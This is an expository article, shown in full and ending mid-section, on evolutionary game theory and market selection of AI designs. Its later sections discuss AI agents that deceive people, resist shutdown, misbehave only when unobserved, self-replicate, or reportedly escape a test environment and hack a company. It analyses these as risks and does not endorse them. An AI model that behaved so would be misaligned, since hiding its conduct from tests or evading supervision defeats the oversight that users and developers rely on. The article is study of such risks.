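# Evolutionary game theory and the spread of AI designs through markets and user choice

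## How evolutionary game theory describes competition between products

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies gain or lose share in a population whose members tend to copy whatever earns more. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces its origins in biology to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price published a mathematical account of contests between animals. Social scientists now use the same mathematics to study habits, technologies and business practices, which spread by imitation rather than biological reproduction.

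Competition between AI systems fits this description fairly well. Someone picks an assistant, hears that a colleague gets better results from another, and switches or stays. Firms do much the same with the systems they buy. Nobody has to test every product or predict what everyone else will do, but together their choices determine which kinds of system become common, and so whether harmful ones spread or die out.

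The terms of evolutionary game theory apply to products with small changes. The population is the set of users. A strategy, which in biology might be a way of fighting over food, is here a design, meaning a type of AI system that a user can adopt. The payoff is a single number, the benefits a user gets from a design minus its costs. This payoff is also called fitness when it determines how often other users copy the design. A design is fit when its adopters get, or think they get, more than the adopters of its rivals, so a fit design isn't necessarily a good one.

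### The economic ancestry

Economists described market selection before biologists developed the equations of evolutionary game theory. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) challenged the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Alchian argued that under uncertainty no firm can know which action will maximise its profit, and that economists don't need to assume it does. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasoning. In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows where the petrol is can predict which road will still have traffic on it, even though the travellers didn't plan their routes.

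Alchian then added learning to his account, mostly through copying visible success. He explicitly compared the process to biology, with imitation corresponding to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. In this argument, survival depends on outperforming actual competitors, so if a market offers only bad designs, one of them will still win.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built working models on this basis in their book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In the most elaborate of them, profitable firms expand, while unprofitable ones shrink and search for better techniques. Nelson and Winter later wrote in *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (2002) that skills and routines govern what firms do, and that learning and selection shape the routines. The approach never became dominant in economics. It had more influence on the study of management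 and technology, according to *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, a retrospective on the 1982 book.

### The replicator equation

Suppose users choose between two designs, a safe one and an unsafe one, and let x be the market share of the safe design. The replicator equation for this market is

x′ = x(1 − x)(payoff of safe − payoff of unsafe)

where x′ is the rate at which the share changes. The bracket with the payoffs sets the direction: whichever design pays its users more gains share. The factor x(1 − x) reflects how copying works. A user switches after comparing notes with someone who chose differently, and such meetings are rare when nearly everyone has the same design. They are most frequent when the market is evenly split. With more than two designs the principle is the same, and Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*,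 give the general form: each design's share grows in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the population average.

The later arguments can be compared using one example. An unsafe assistant gives its user a benefit of 5 and does harm of 3, while a safe assistant does no harm but gives a benefit of only 4, perhaps because it declines some requests. Suppose for now that the user bears and sees all the harm. The unsafe assistant is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 to its user and the safe one is worth 4. The safe assistant leads by 2, so the equation becomes x′ = 2x(1 − x).

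In the exact solution to this equation, the ratio of safe users to unsafe users, x/(1 − x), grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, in every unit of time. If the safe design starts with 1% of the market, the ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 when e²ᵗ = 99, at t = ln(99)/2, or about 2.3 time units. After another 2.3 units, the safe design has 99% of the market. Its share follows the S-shaped curve familiar from the adoption of new products, growing slowly at first, fast in the middle and slowly again at the end. How long a time unit lasts in weeks or years depends on how often users compare designs and switch, which one would have to measure.

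This result depends on the supposition that users see the harm and bear it themselves. If the harm were hidden or fell on somebody else, users would compare a benefit of 5 with a benefit of 4, and the safe design would die out under the same equation.

### Three ways a market can end up

In the example, payoffs do not depend on market share, but in practice they often do. An assistant can become more useful as more people use it, because colleagues share templates and tools for it, or less useful, because a crowded service slows down. The table shows what the replicator equation predicts when each effect is added to the example.

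| Market | Payoff of safe | Payoff of unsafe | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs do not depend on shares | 4 | 2 | Safe takes over from any share above zero |
| Bonus of up to 3 for having what others have | 4 + 3x | 2 + 3(1 − x) | Safe takes over from above 1/6 and vanishes from below 1/6 |
| Crowding cost of up to 3 | 4 − 3x | 2 − 3(1 − x) | Shares settle at 5/6 safe and 1/6 unsafe |

In one case, called dominance, one design is the better choice at every market share. In another, both designs survive. If either grows past its equilibrium share, it becomes crowded, its payoff falls, and its share shrinks back.

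The middle case matters most for safety because the starting share determines which design wins. The two payoffs are equal at x = 1/6, which is called the tipping share. The safe design's share grows above this point, where its payoff is higher, and shrinks below it. A safe assistant that enters the market at 1% therefore disappears, even though users would get 7 each if everyone had it, compared with 5 each if everyone had the unsafe one.

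In general, suppose a safe user gets p from dealing with another safe user and q from dealing with an unsafe one, while an unsafe user gets r from a safe user and s from another unsafe one. If p > r and s > q, either design can hold the market once everyone uses it, and the safe design's tipping share is (s − q)/(p − q − r + s). In the table's middle row, p = 7, q = 4, r = 2 and s = 5, so the tipping share is 1/6.

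When either of two designs can hold a market, the risk-dominant design is the one that does better against an even mix of both. The safe design is risk-dominant if p + q > r + s, or equivalently if its tipping share is below one half. Here it is risk-dominant, averaging 5.5 against the unsafe design's 3.5. But a design can be risk-dominant even when all users would be better off with the other one. Suppose a safe assistant is worth 6 to its user when it deals with other safe assistants and nothing otherwise, while an unsafe one is always worth 4. Everyone would prefer an all-safe market, but the safe design averages only 3 against an even mix, so the unsafe design is risk-dominant. The safe design then needs two thirds of the market before it can grow by itself.

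### Small markets, where chance matters

The replicator equation treats the population as infinitely large, which removes the effect of chance. Real adoption often starts with one person in an office, who may drop the new assistant before anybody has copied the choice. To include such chance events, modellers need an imitation rule for single decisions. They usually use the Fermi rule, named after a function from statistical physics. It is still widely used, recently in *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026).

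The rule works as follows. Pick two users at random. The first compares payoffs with the second and copies the second user's design with probability

1/(1 + exp(−βd))

where d is the second user's payoff minus the first user's. The number β is the selection intensity, the strength with which a payoff difference affects the chance of copying. At β = 0 payoffs are irrelevant and the user in effect tosses a coin. Take β = 0.1 and the lead of 2 from the example: an unsafe user who meets a safe one switches with probability 0.55, and a safe user who meets an unsafe one switches with probability 0.45. At β = 1 the first figure rises to 0.88, and at very high β users always copy the better-off. A low β suits a market in which people judge from a few tries or from hearsay, and so often switch the wrong way.

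The rule depends only on payoff differences. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) notes that adding the same amount to every payoff therefore changes nothing, and that multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. A value of β therefore means little without the units of the payoffs.

Now follow the number of safe users in a population of 100, starting from one. Each time the number changes, it moves up or down by one, and the odds of up against down are exp(βd) to 1. With β = 0.1 and d = 2 that is about 1.22 to 1. The process resembles a gambler with a slightly favourable coin, and it stops only when the count reaches 0 or 100. If it reaches 100 the safe design has gone to fixation, meaning that it has taken over the whole finite population. For a constant lead d, Traulsen and Hauert give the probability of fixation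 from i adopters among N users as

(1 − exp(−βdi)) / (1 − exp(−βdN))

For a single adopter, the numerator is 1 − exp(−0.2), about 0.18, and the denominator is almost exactly 1. The safe design therefore has about an 18% chance of spreading from one user to the whole population. If the two designs had equal payoffs, the chance would be 1/N, or 1%, since each of the 100 users would be equally likely to be the one whose choice everyone ends up copying.

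A probability of 0.18 is much higher than pure chance would give, but the better product still fails about four times out of five. Nearly all of these failures come early, when a few unlucky switches can wipe the design out. With ten adopters, the probability of taking over is already 0.86. The intensity of selection, β, matters just as much. A single adopter's design takes over with probability 0.02 at β = 0.01 and 0.86 at β = 1. Under the same formula, the chance that a single unsafe adopter's design takes over from 99 safe ones at β = 0.1 is below one in a billion.

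A tipping share makes it harder for a new design to take over, though less than one might expect. If each design gets the bonus of up to 3 from the table, the safe design earns less than its rival until it has about 17 of the 100 users. In an infinite population, a safe design starting at 1% would fail to spread. In the finite population at β = 0.1, a design with a single adopter still takes over with a probability of about 0.015, slightly better than chance, because users sometimes copy the lower-earning design often enough for it to pass the tipping share. When users copy more carefully, at β = 1, the probability drops to roughly 1 in 39,000. Traulsen and Hauert state that under weak selection in large populations, a newcomer does better than chance if its tipping share is below one third.

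So far, a design that has vanished stays gone, but mutation can bring it back. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) includes mutation by making copying accurate only with probability 1 − μ, where μ is a small number. In a market, mutations would be users who try another design on a whim or because a new colleague brought it. No state is then permanent, so designs can be compared by how much of the time each holds the market. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, this depends only on the two fixation probabilities. In the original example with β as low as 0.01, the population would be all safe about 88% of the time. Where each design can hold the market, the risk-dominant one is more likely to displace the other, and so holds a large population more of the time. Under the Fermi rule, this is true at every selection intensity.

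### From copying to the equation

*Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives a short proof that the replicator equation follows from a simple model of imitation. In the model, a user compares payoffs with another user chosen at random and copies that user only if they did better, with a probability proportional to the difference. Adding up the expected gains and losses of each design, and letting the population grow without limit so that luck averages out, gives exactly the replicator equation, apart from a change in the unit of time.

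The Fermi rule does not give exactly the replicator equation, because its switching probability is not proportional to the payoff gap d. When users compare average payoffs, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, obtain x′ = x(1 − x) tanh(βd/2) for a very large population. For small β, this is approximately the replicator equation with the rate of change multiplied by β/2. At β = 0.1 and d = 2, the two differ by about a third of one per cent. For large β, the speed levels off because the probability of switching cannot exceed one. Market shares move in the same direction under both equations, and any tipping share is the same.

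That agreement depends on users comparing averages. Real people compare their recent experiences, and for rare harms this can reverse the result. Suppose the unsafe assistant's average harm of 3 comes from a harm of 30 that occurs one time in ten. Users who copy in proportion to the payoff gap still move towards the safe design, because the rare harm counts in proportion to its size. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, they move towards the unsafe design. Nine times out of ten they meet an unsafe user who is doing better, and the tenth time the harm, however large, can at most make one switch certain. At β = 0.1 the safe design spreads again. So users who respond more sharply to what they see can end up with the worse product, even if nobody hides anything from them.

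### What the method leaves out

The model doesn't include prices, but they are easy to add. If the safe assistant costs its user 1 more than the unsafe one, its payoff advantage falls from 2 to 1, and its share takes 4.6 time units to grow from 1% to 50%, instead of 2.3. If it costs over 2 more, it loses to the unsafe assistant.

The replicator equation has a deeper weakness, which appears when a seller considers future profits in setting prices. *Evolutionary Consumers Imply Monopolies Exit*, by Hummel and McAfee, models a monopolist of this kind whose consumers follow the equation and value the product differently. After a long time, nearly all of those who value it more have adopted it. The factor x(1 − x), where x is the share of them who have adopted, is then close to zero, so they hardly react to price. The monopolist therefore charges as much as possible until sales dwindle to nothing.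 Hummel and McAfee regard this as a fault in the equation, since real customers who are overcharged for years notice and leave. The equation probably also understates how fast users would abandon an AI design that had 99% of the market and turned out to be harmful. Its forecasts are more reliable for intermediate market shares than for shares near 0% or 100%.

Users in these models also have no foresight. They never adopt a design because they expect it to win, or avoid one because of what it may do next year. Alchian did not deny that people have some foresight, but he thought economists could predict a good deal without assuming it. The models also simplify by treating all users as alike and equally likely to meet. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) want more of this modelling applied to mixed societies of people and machines, but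 they call many of the existing models highly stylised. They say these models omit, among other things, the differences between users and the possibility that AI agents with the same owner act together.

The evidence that real markets behave like the equation is mixed. Cantner, Krüger and Söllner (2012), in *Product Quality, Product Price, and Share Dynamics in the German Compact Car Market*, scored car models sold between 2001 and 2006 by how much quality they offered for their price. As the theory predicts, models with above-average scores gained market share and models well below the average lost it. However, Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2016), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, concede that the pure model has found little empirical support overall, and they extend it to firms linked by supply chains to explain why. Cars are also a favourable case because buyers can look up most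 of what went into the score, while the safety of an AI assistant is harder to look up.

Finally, the replicator equation cannot introduce new designs, because a design with a share of zero stays at zero, however good it would have been. Nelson (1995), in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, notes that evolutionary game theory mostly starts from a fixed, finite list of strategies, whereas people who study long-run economic change want to know where new strategies come from. Mutation, as described above, only brings back designs already on the list. For AI systems, developers decide which designs to build and sell, and users can select only from those.

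## The argument that competition selects for selfish AI, and the objections

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between developers will end up favouring AI systems that work against people, even if hardly anyone sets out to build them. The argument combines the claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls an AI agent selfish if it has no motivation to cooperate with humans. Such an agent would deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off whenever that helped it.

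### The premises

Natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, some survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the traits that gave their parents the advantage. These conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to AI. AI systems differ, some are far more widely used than others, and developers copy and modify the successful ones. AI generations can be very short, and Hendrycks thinks millions could pass within a human lifetime.

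What counts as inheritance depends on what people copy, and with AI they copy several things.

| What is copied | How it comes to vary | How it is passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Developers retrain and adjust models | Developers build new models from old ones, or copy published weights |
| Prompts, the written instructions given to a model | Users and firms rewrite them | People share and reuse the ones that work |
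| Product features | Companies redesign their products | Rivals imitate what sells |
| Company practices, such as testing before release | Managers tighten or relax them | Staff keep them up and competitors adopt them |

Hendrycks's examples fall in different rows of the table. In one, firms give their agents different goals and restrictions, so the prompts vary. In another, companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones, so features or weights are inherited. The difference affects what competition selects. If companies that test less win customers, light testing spreads through the industry, but the models' weights may be no more selfish than before. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) also distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing models or agents, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. It adds a third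 kind, in which AI agents themselves direct the search for improvements.

The next premise is that competition weakens human control over what gets copied. Hendrycks illustrates this with an explicitly hypothetical story. In it, firms delegate work to AI because it is cheaper and faster. At first people check the results carefully, but after months or years without a correction they drop the checks to save money. The tasks they hand over become vaguer, and the agents get access to bank accounts and authority over other agents. Firms that resist these changes lose to their competitors. Once AI systems also do much of the work of building their successors, people have little control over what those successors are like.

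The last premise is that selection under these conditions favours selfish traits. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and occasionally something profitable that the first can't, so over time it comes out ahead. *AI and Evolution* gives the same argument in brief and adds the condition that people do not detect the bad behaviour. Hendrycks also argues that the mechanisms behind human altruism, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, may fail to restrain AI. It would also not be enough for some developers to build well-behaved systems, since others would build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

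The example of the two firms does not fully support the conclusion. An agent that breaks the law for its owner's profit harms outsiders but still serves its owner. Market selection is less likely to produce an agent that works against its owner. Under the replicator equation, an assistant that takes from its adopters should lose share. It can gain share only if they don't notice or no longer choose which assistant to use. The argument therefore depends on its middle premise, the loss of control.

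### An economy in which machines make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents an economic model that shows how small a loss of control might be enough. In the model, firms buy machines to make a profit, and the machines produce both consumer goods and more machines. The machines are not hostile to people and don't compete with them.

Each firm in the model runs one machine on electricity, which is in fixed supply. The machine's software contains a number h. The machine turns its first h units of output into new machines and the rest into consumer goods, and it installs a copy of its own software on every machine it makes. The firm can't change the software. It decides only how much electricity to supply, which can be none. Production uses machines up, so in an efficient economy h is 1, meaning that each machine replaces itself once and turns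 the rest of its output into consumer goods.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine receiving e units of electricity produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output, and that one million units of electricity are available. People then consume most when there are one million machines. Each gets one unit of electricity and produces 2 units of output: one replacement machine and one unit of goods. If machines, goods and electricity all cost 1 per unit, a firm takes in 2 and spends 2 per machine, making the zero profit that economists expect under perfect competition. Suppose a copying error then produces a few machines with h = 1.5, which each make 1.5 machines and only 0.5 units of goods.

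If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay for faulty machines that make too few goods, and the price of those machines can fall to zero. A firm that owns one would then earn 0.5 from its goods and nothing from the copies, but would have to pay 1 for electricity, so it leaves the machine unplugged and the line dies out. Ely and Szentes point out that transparency does not guarantee this. If buyers can see the difference but still pay 1 for every machine, a firm earns as much from copies as from goods, so it runs the faulty machine as usual and the fault spreads.

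If buyers can't tell machines apart, all machines sell at the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The faulty ones multiply by 1.5 in each generation while the others only replace themselves, so the efficient economy is unstable. The model's only other equilibrium is stable. In the example, it has three million machines, each with a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to produce one unit of output. All of that output goes into a replacement machine, and people get nothing. No mutant can invade, because no machine can make more than one copy with so little electricity.

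The main theorem covers the case in between, where buyers have good but imperfect information. Before buying a machine, a firm sees a reading of how many machines its maker produced. The reading equals the true number plus a random error between −a and a. A normal machine makes one copy, so any reading from 1 − a to 1 + a is consistent with normal software, and machines with such readings sell at the normal price. A machine that makes 1 + d copies gives itself away only when its reading exceeds 1 + a. Even if buyers scrap every machine whose reading is too high, the faulty line grows in each generation by the factor

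(1 + d) × (probability that the reading looks normal)

For small d, the gain from extra copies is proportional to d. The chance of detection shrinks faster than d, because only errors close to the upper limit push the reading out of range, and such errors are rare. A machine with a small enough d therefore always spreads. Suppose the limit a is 0.1 and the likelihood of an error falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at a. The chance of detection is then 50d². A machine that makes 1% too many copies gets caught 0.5% of the time, and its line grows by a factor of about 1.005 per generation. One that makes 5% too many gets caught 12.5% of the time, and its line shrinks by 8% per generation. Ely and Szentes prove that however accurate the readings are, short of perfect, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which people consume nothing.

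This result depends on several assumptions. One is that the probability of errors falls smoothly to zero at the limit. If instead all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the chance of detection would be 5d, and the growth factor (1 + d)(1 − 5d) would be below one for every positive d. Buyers who scrapped everything out of range would then keep the efficient economy stable despite their imperfect information. Most real measurement errors do tail off, so the assumption is reasonable, but imperfect information alone doesn't produce the catastrophe.

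The theorem also shows the direction of change but not its speed. In the example with tapering errors, the fastest-growing faulty line takes about 140 generations to double. If readings were ten times as accurate, it would take about 14,000. Buyers in the model ignore a line's history. They treat any reading within the normal range as proof of normal software, even if the machine's ancestors have read slightly high for a century. Someone who kept records would have good grounds for suspicion after about 70 generations, half the time the line takes to double.

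Finally, nobody in the model can overwrite a machine's software. A firm that could reinstall the efficient version on each new machine would end the process at once. Developers can still do something like this with AI systems by retraining or withdrawing them. Ely and Szentes regard machines that make machines as a simplified picture of AI that helps to produce more AI, and they mention the use of AI in training as a present-day example. The model fits better the more of that work people leave unchecked. Even with all these qualifications, the argument still holds for small deviations, which buyers find hard to price because they are hard to see.

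### Selection by people as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully traits are copied, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in design, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Some populations are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution, while others meet little more than the minimal definition, such as most computer viruses, which multiply at different rates but do not mutate.

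On this map, AI is far from the textbook cases. Animals inherit from one or two parents, while AI companies constantly take ideas from each other and from older products, so lines of descent become tangled. New versions can also differ greatly from old ones. Above all, people direct the process with some foresight, choosing which variations to try and, more importantly, which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's broad definition, which covers breeding by humans, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

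Dogs are their main counterexample. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing. All of Lewontin's conditions hold and the competition is ruthless, yet the result is the opposite of selfish. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. OpenAI developed GPT-5, for example; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

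Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. It depends on what the breeders want. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might want lethal AI. For AI sold on a market, the breeders are customers, companies and regulators, whose separate decisions can produce a result none of them intended. Boudry and Friederich take this worry seriously and answer it with the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it and a disaster can help to ruin a company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer while its critics were predicting that competition would erode its standards.

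They see two ways AI may be harder to govern. It has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, though they can for a reactor. It is also opaque, even to the engineers who build it. But breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. They had accidents, including poisonous potato varieties, but their selection still wasn't blind.

The domestication argument succeeds against the claim that competition by itself breeds selfishness, but it is less reassuring than the example of dogs suggests. A farmer who breeds a vicious dog is likely to be among the first people it bites. The buyer of an AI system may never meet the people it harms, and may take years to find out what it does when nobody is watching. Aviation is a similarly favourable comparison, because crashes are public. If the outcome depends on what the selectors want and can see, the argument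 does not support a general forecast that AI will be safe.

Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI systems could escape human control over their reproduction, as domesticated animals do when they go feral. An AI system could do this by copying itself without supervision, as a computer virus does. If such systems varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich, like Hendrycks, would expect them to develop a drive for self-preservation and dominance and to resist being switched off. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of undergoing blind selection, though nothing guarantees that the plans would suit people.

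### The exchange of 2026

Researchers disagreed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 about how close AI is to evolving outside human control. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry had published a paper there on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo evolution. They distinguished a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which they do not. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarised their recommendation as saying that human control over the reproduction of AI must be centralised and complete. Boudry agreed in a reply in the journal that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but argued that they had overstated how near it was.

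Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that the breeder scenario is dangerous too. As AI systems grow more complex, breeders can judge them only by their "phenotype", the biological term for outward traits and behaviour, and behavioural tests are poor at finding rare, catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and others in which models broke into computers and copied themselves there. They agree that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. They want regulators to act on the worst case because some experts think society could collapse.

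In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that breeders of AI will see only its behaviour, but replies that dog breeders also saw only behaviour. He rejects the appeal to the worst case because doing without a technology also does harm. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. Yet he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the most concrete policy question.

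They still dispute how much the present evidence proves. A reader who answered Boudry pointed to an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that an AI system can escape human supervision, but a feral population would also need copies that keep running, differ from one another and pass on their differences for many generations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, observe that the line between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to govern until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. Without such thresholds, it is also hard to settle who is right about how close the danger is.

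### Does selecting for docility produce docility?

A buyer who wants a docile assistant, one that accepts correction and stays within its instructions, can select only for assistants that look docile. Dog breeders could also select only for apparent docility, and they still got docile dogs. The domestication argument works only if the same kind of selection produces docile AI.

Boudry thinks that talk of deceptive AI mistakes the appearance of deception for the real thing. In biology, deception needs no conscious intention. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread because the mimicry works. He argues that a language model gains nothing in this way, since its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

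This is plausible for a single conversation but much less so for a design in a market. Users keep and recommend assistants that seem trustworthy, and developers build on the versions that sold well or scored well in tests. If a design spreads because it looks more docile than it is, the feedback that Boudry asks for is present, and the design, like the moth, doesn't need a hidden motive.

How much real docility the buyer gets can be worked out with the Price equation, named after the same George Price who helped to found evolutionary game theory. When copies are exact, it states that the average of any trait changes in one generation by the trait's covariance with fitness, divided by average fitness. Let D be a design's real docility, meaning how it behaves when nobody is checking, and let P be the extra docility it shows under test. If buyers copy designs in proportion to D + P, then

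change in average D = (variance of D + covariance of D and P) / average fitness

When D and P are unrelated, their covariance is zero and selection raises both real docility (D) and show (P). Whichever varies more among the designs on offer rises faster. But the designs that look best under test may tend to behave worst outside it. With a variance of 1 for D, a variance of 4 for P and a covariance of −1.5, for example, real docility falls by half a point for every two points that apparent docility rises. The buyer sees only apparent docility, which selection raises in both cases.

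*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the long run. In this model, AI programs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each program's successors get. People therefore fully control reproduction, as Boudry and Friederich require for domestication, but not variation. In general, fitness need not rise, because programs may design worse successors. Harris therefore adds two assumptions: fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then only reproduces itself unchanged. Under these assumptions, good designs are never lost, and the population concentrates on the highest fitness that any line of descent can reach. If that fitness is the sum of real usefulness and success in deceiving human evaluators, evolution favours both.

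The result depends heavily on the assumption that deception adds to fitness, and the model leaves out evaluators who learn from being fooled. Still, it shows that control over reproduction is not enough if those in control can be misled. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgement. That may work for selecting capable systems, but it is harder to see how it would select for docility, because nobody has a well-defined task that measures how a system behaves outside tests.

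Boudry and Friederich anticipate part of this objection. They reply that an AI agent that hides its selfishness from breeders must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. In a Darwinian account, the hidden trait would also have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. The reply is fair as an account of origins, but selection can act on a trait whatever its origin. Training might produce a system that behaves well in situations resembling tests and less well elsewhere, without anyone or the system itself planning it. Buyers would then be choosing among systems, some of which have this flaw.

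Suppose there are 1,000 designs, of which 900 are docile, 90 misbehave openly and 10 misbehave only when unobserved. In each round, buyers test every design and drop those that fail. The designs that misbehave openly fail half the time, and the others always pass. After ten rounds, the openly misbehaving designs are almost certainly all gone, and the share of bad designs has fallen from 10% to about 1%. Selection has produced a good deal of real docility, as it did in dog breeding. But the test can't catch the bad designs that remain, so more rounds of it won't remove them.

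What happens to those ten designs then depends on whether their hidden misbehaviour gives them an advantage. If it makes no difference, they stay at about 1%. If it makes them look slightly more useful, so that users copy them 2% more often per round, they become as common as the docile designs after about 230 rounds. If it puts them at a disadvantage, because they waste effort or users sometimes find out, they decline. Dog owners mostly found out, since they lived with their animals for years and saw them on good days and bad. A buyer of AI who wants the same result has to pay to observe the system in ordinary use or examine its internal workings.

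## What users know: selection when safety is costly to check

Users can select for safety only as far as they can see it. In the running example, an unsafe assistant gives its user a benefit of 5 and does harm of 3, while a safe one gives 4 and does no harm. Suppose that users bear all the harm but notice only a fraction q of it. The unsafe assistant's perceived payoff, meaning what users believe it is worth, is then 5 − 3q. If users copy one another on that basis, the replicator equation becomes

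x′ = x(1 − x)(3q − 1)

because 4 − (5 − 3q) = 3q − 1. The safe design spreads if q is above 1/3 and dies out if q is below it. Just below the threshold, everyone ends up with an assistant that is really worth 2 to them, although a rival worth 4 was on sale. Just above it, the safe design wins slowly. At q = 0.4 its perceived lead is 0.2 instead of 2, so it needs about 23 time units to grow from 1% to 50% of the market, where fully informed users would take 2.3.

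More generally, the threshold for q is the benefit users give up for safety divided by the harm they avoid. If the safe assistant gave a benefit of 4.7 instead of 4, users would need to notice only a tenth of the harm. The more benefit a precaution takes away, the better informed users must be for it to survive.

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof describes a related failure in the used-car market. Sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of the best cars refuse to sell at that price, so average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell.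 The average quality of those cars is p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer. That is less than the price, so no cars are sold.

A developer who pays for safety that customers can't see is like the owner of a good car in Akerlof's used-car market. Akerlof's buyers can't judge a single car, but they know the average quality and lower their offers to match. In the running example, users who notice less than a third of the harm overestimate even the average quality, so they keep adopting. Hidden quality can therefore leave a market with hardly any users if people know the average, or with everyone using a bad product if they don't.

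### Trust as less checking

Users can often find out more if they are willing to spend time, effort or money on checking. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model this choice and define trust as checking less often. This definition is useful because researchers can observe checking, for example by recording how often people verify a chatbot's answers.

Their model has a population of users and a population of developers, and members of each copy the more successful members of their own population. One user and one developer deal with each other for r rounds. The developer is either safe or unsafe throughout. Each check costs the user ε, the monitoring cost, which can be time, money or effort. Users follow one of five strategies:

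- Always adopt, and never check.
- Never adopt.
- Check every round. This user adopts in the first round and afterwards adopts only if the developer was safe in the round before, a strategy that game theorists call tit for tat.
- Check, then trust. This user checks every round until the developer has been safe several times in a row, then adopts regardless and checks only occasionally. If a check finds unsafe behaviour, the user goes back to checking every round.
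- Check, then give up. This user checks every round until the developer has been unsafe several times in a row, then stops adopting and checks only occasionally, in case the developer has improved.

A user gets b per round from a safe system and μb from an unsafe one. If μ is negative, an unsafe system is worse than none. Making a system safe lowers the developer's payoff by c, whether or not anyone adopts it. An unsafe developer loses a penalty v in each round in which the user adopts.

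The table gives average payoffs per round for b = 4, μ = −0.2, ε = 0.5 and r = 10. Developers earn 4 from adoption, safety costs them 1 and the penalty is 0.5. Users who relax their checking do so after three rounds and then check one round in four, so they check 47.5% of rounds overall.

| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe developer | User's payoff, unsafe developer | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
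|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | b = 4 | μb = −0.8 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Check every round | b − ε = 3.5 | μb/r − ε = −0.58 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Check, then trust | b − 0.475ε = 3.76 | μb/r − ε = −0.58 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Check, then give up | b − ε = 3.5 | μb/r − 0.475ε = −0.32 | 3 | 0.35 |

If all users adopt blindly, unsafe developers earn 3.5 per round and safe ones earn 3, because skipping safety saves 1 and the penalty is only 0.5. If all users check, an unsafe developer makes one sale in ten rounds and earns an average of 0.35 per round, while a safe one still earns 3. User checks can therefore make safety more profitable than skipping it, even when the penalty alone does not.

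Bashir and colleagues find that three uniform outcomes can be stable, meaning that the market returns to them after a small disturbance.

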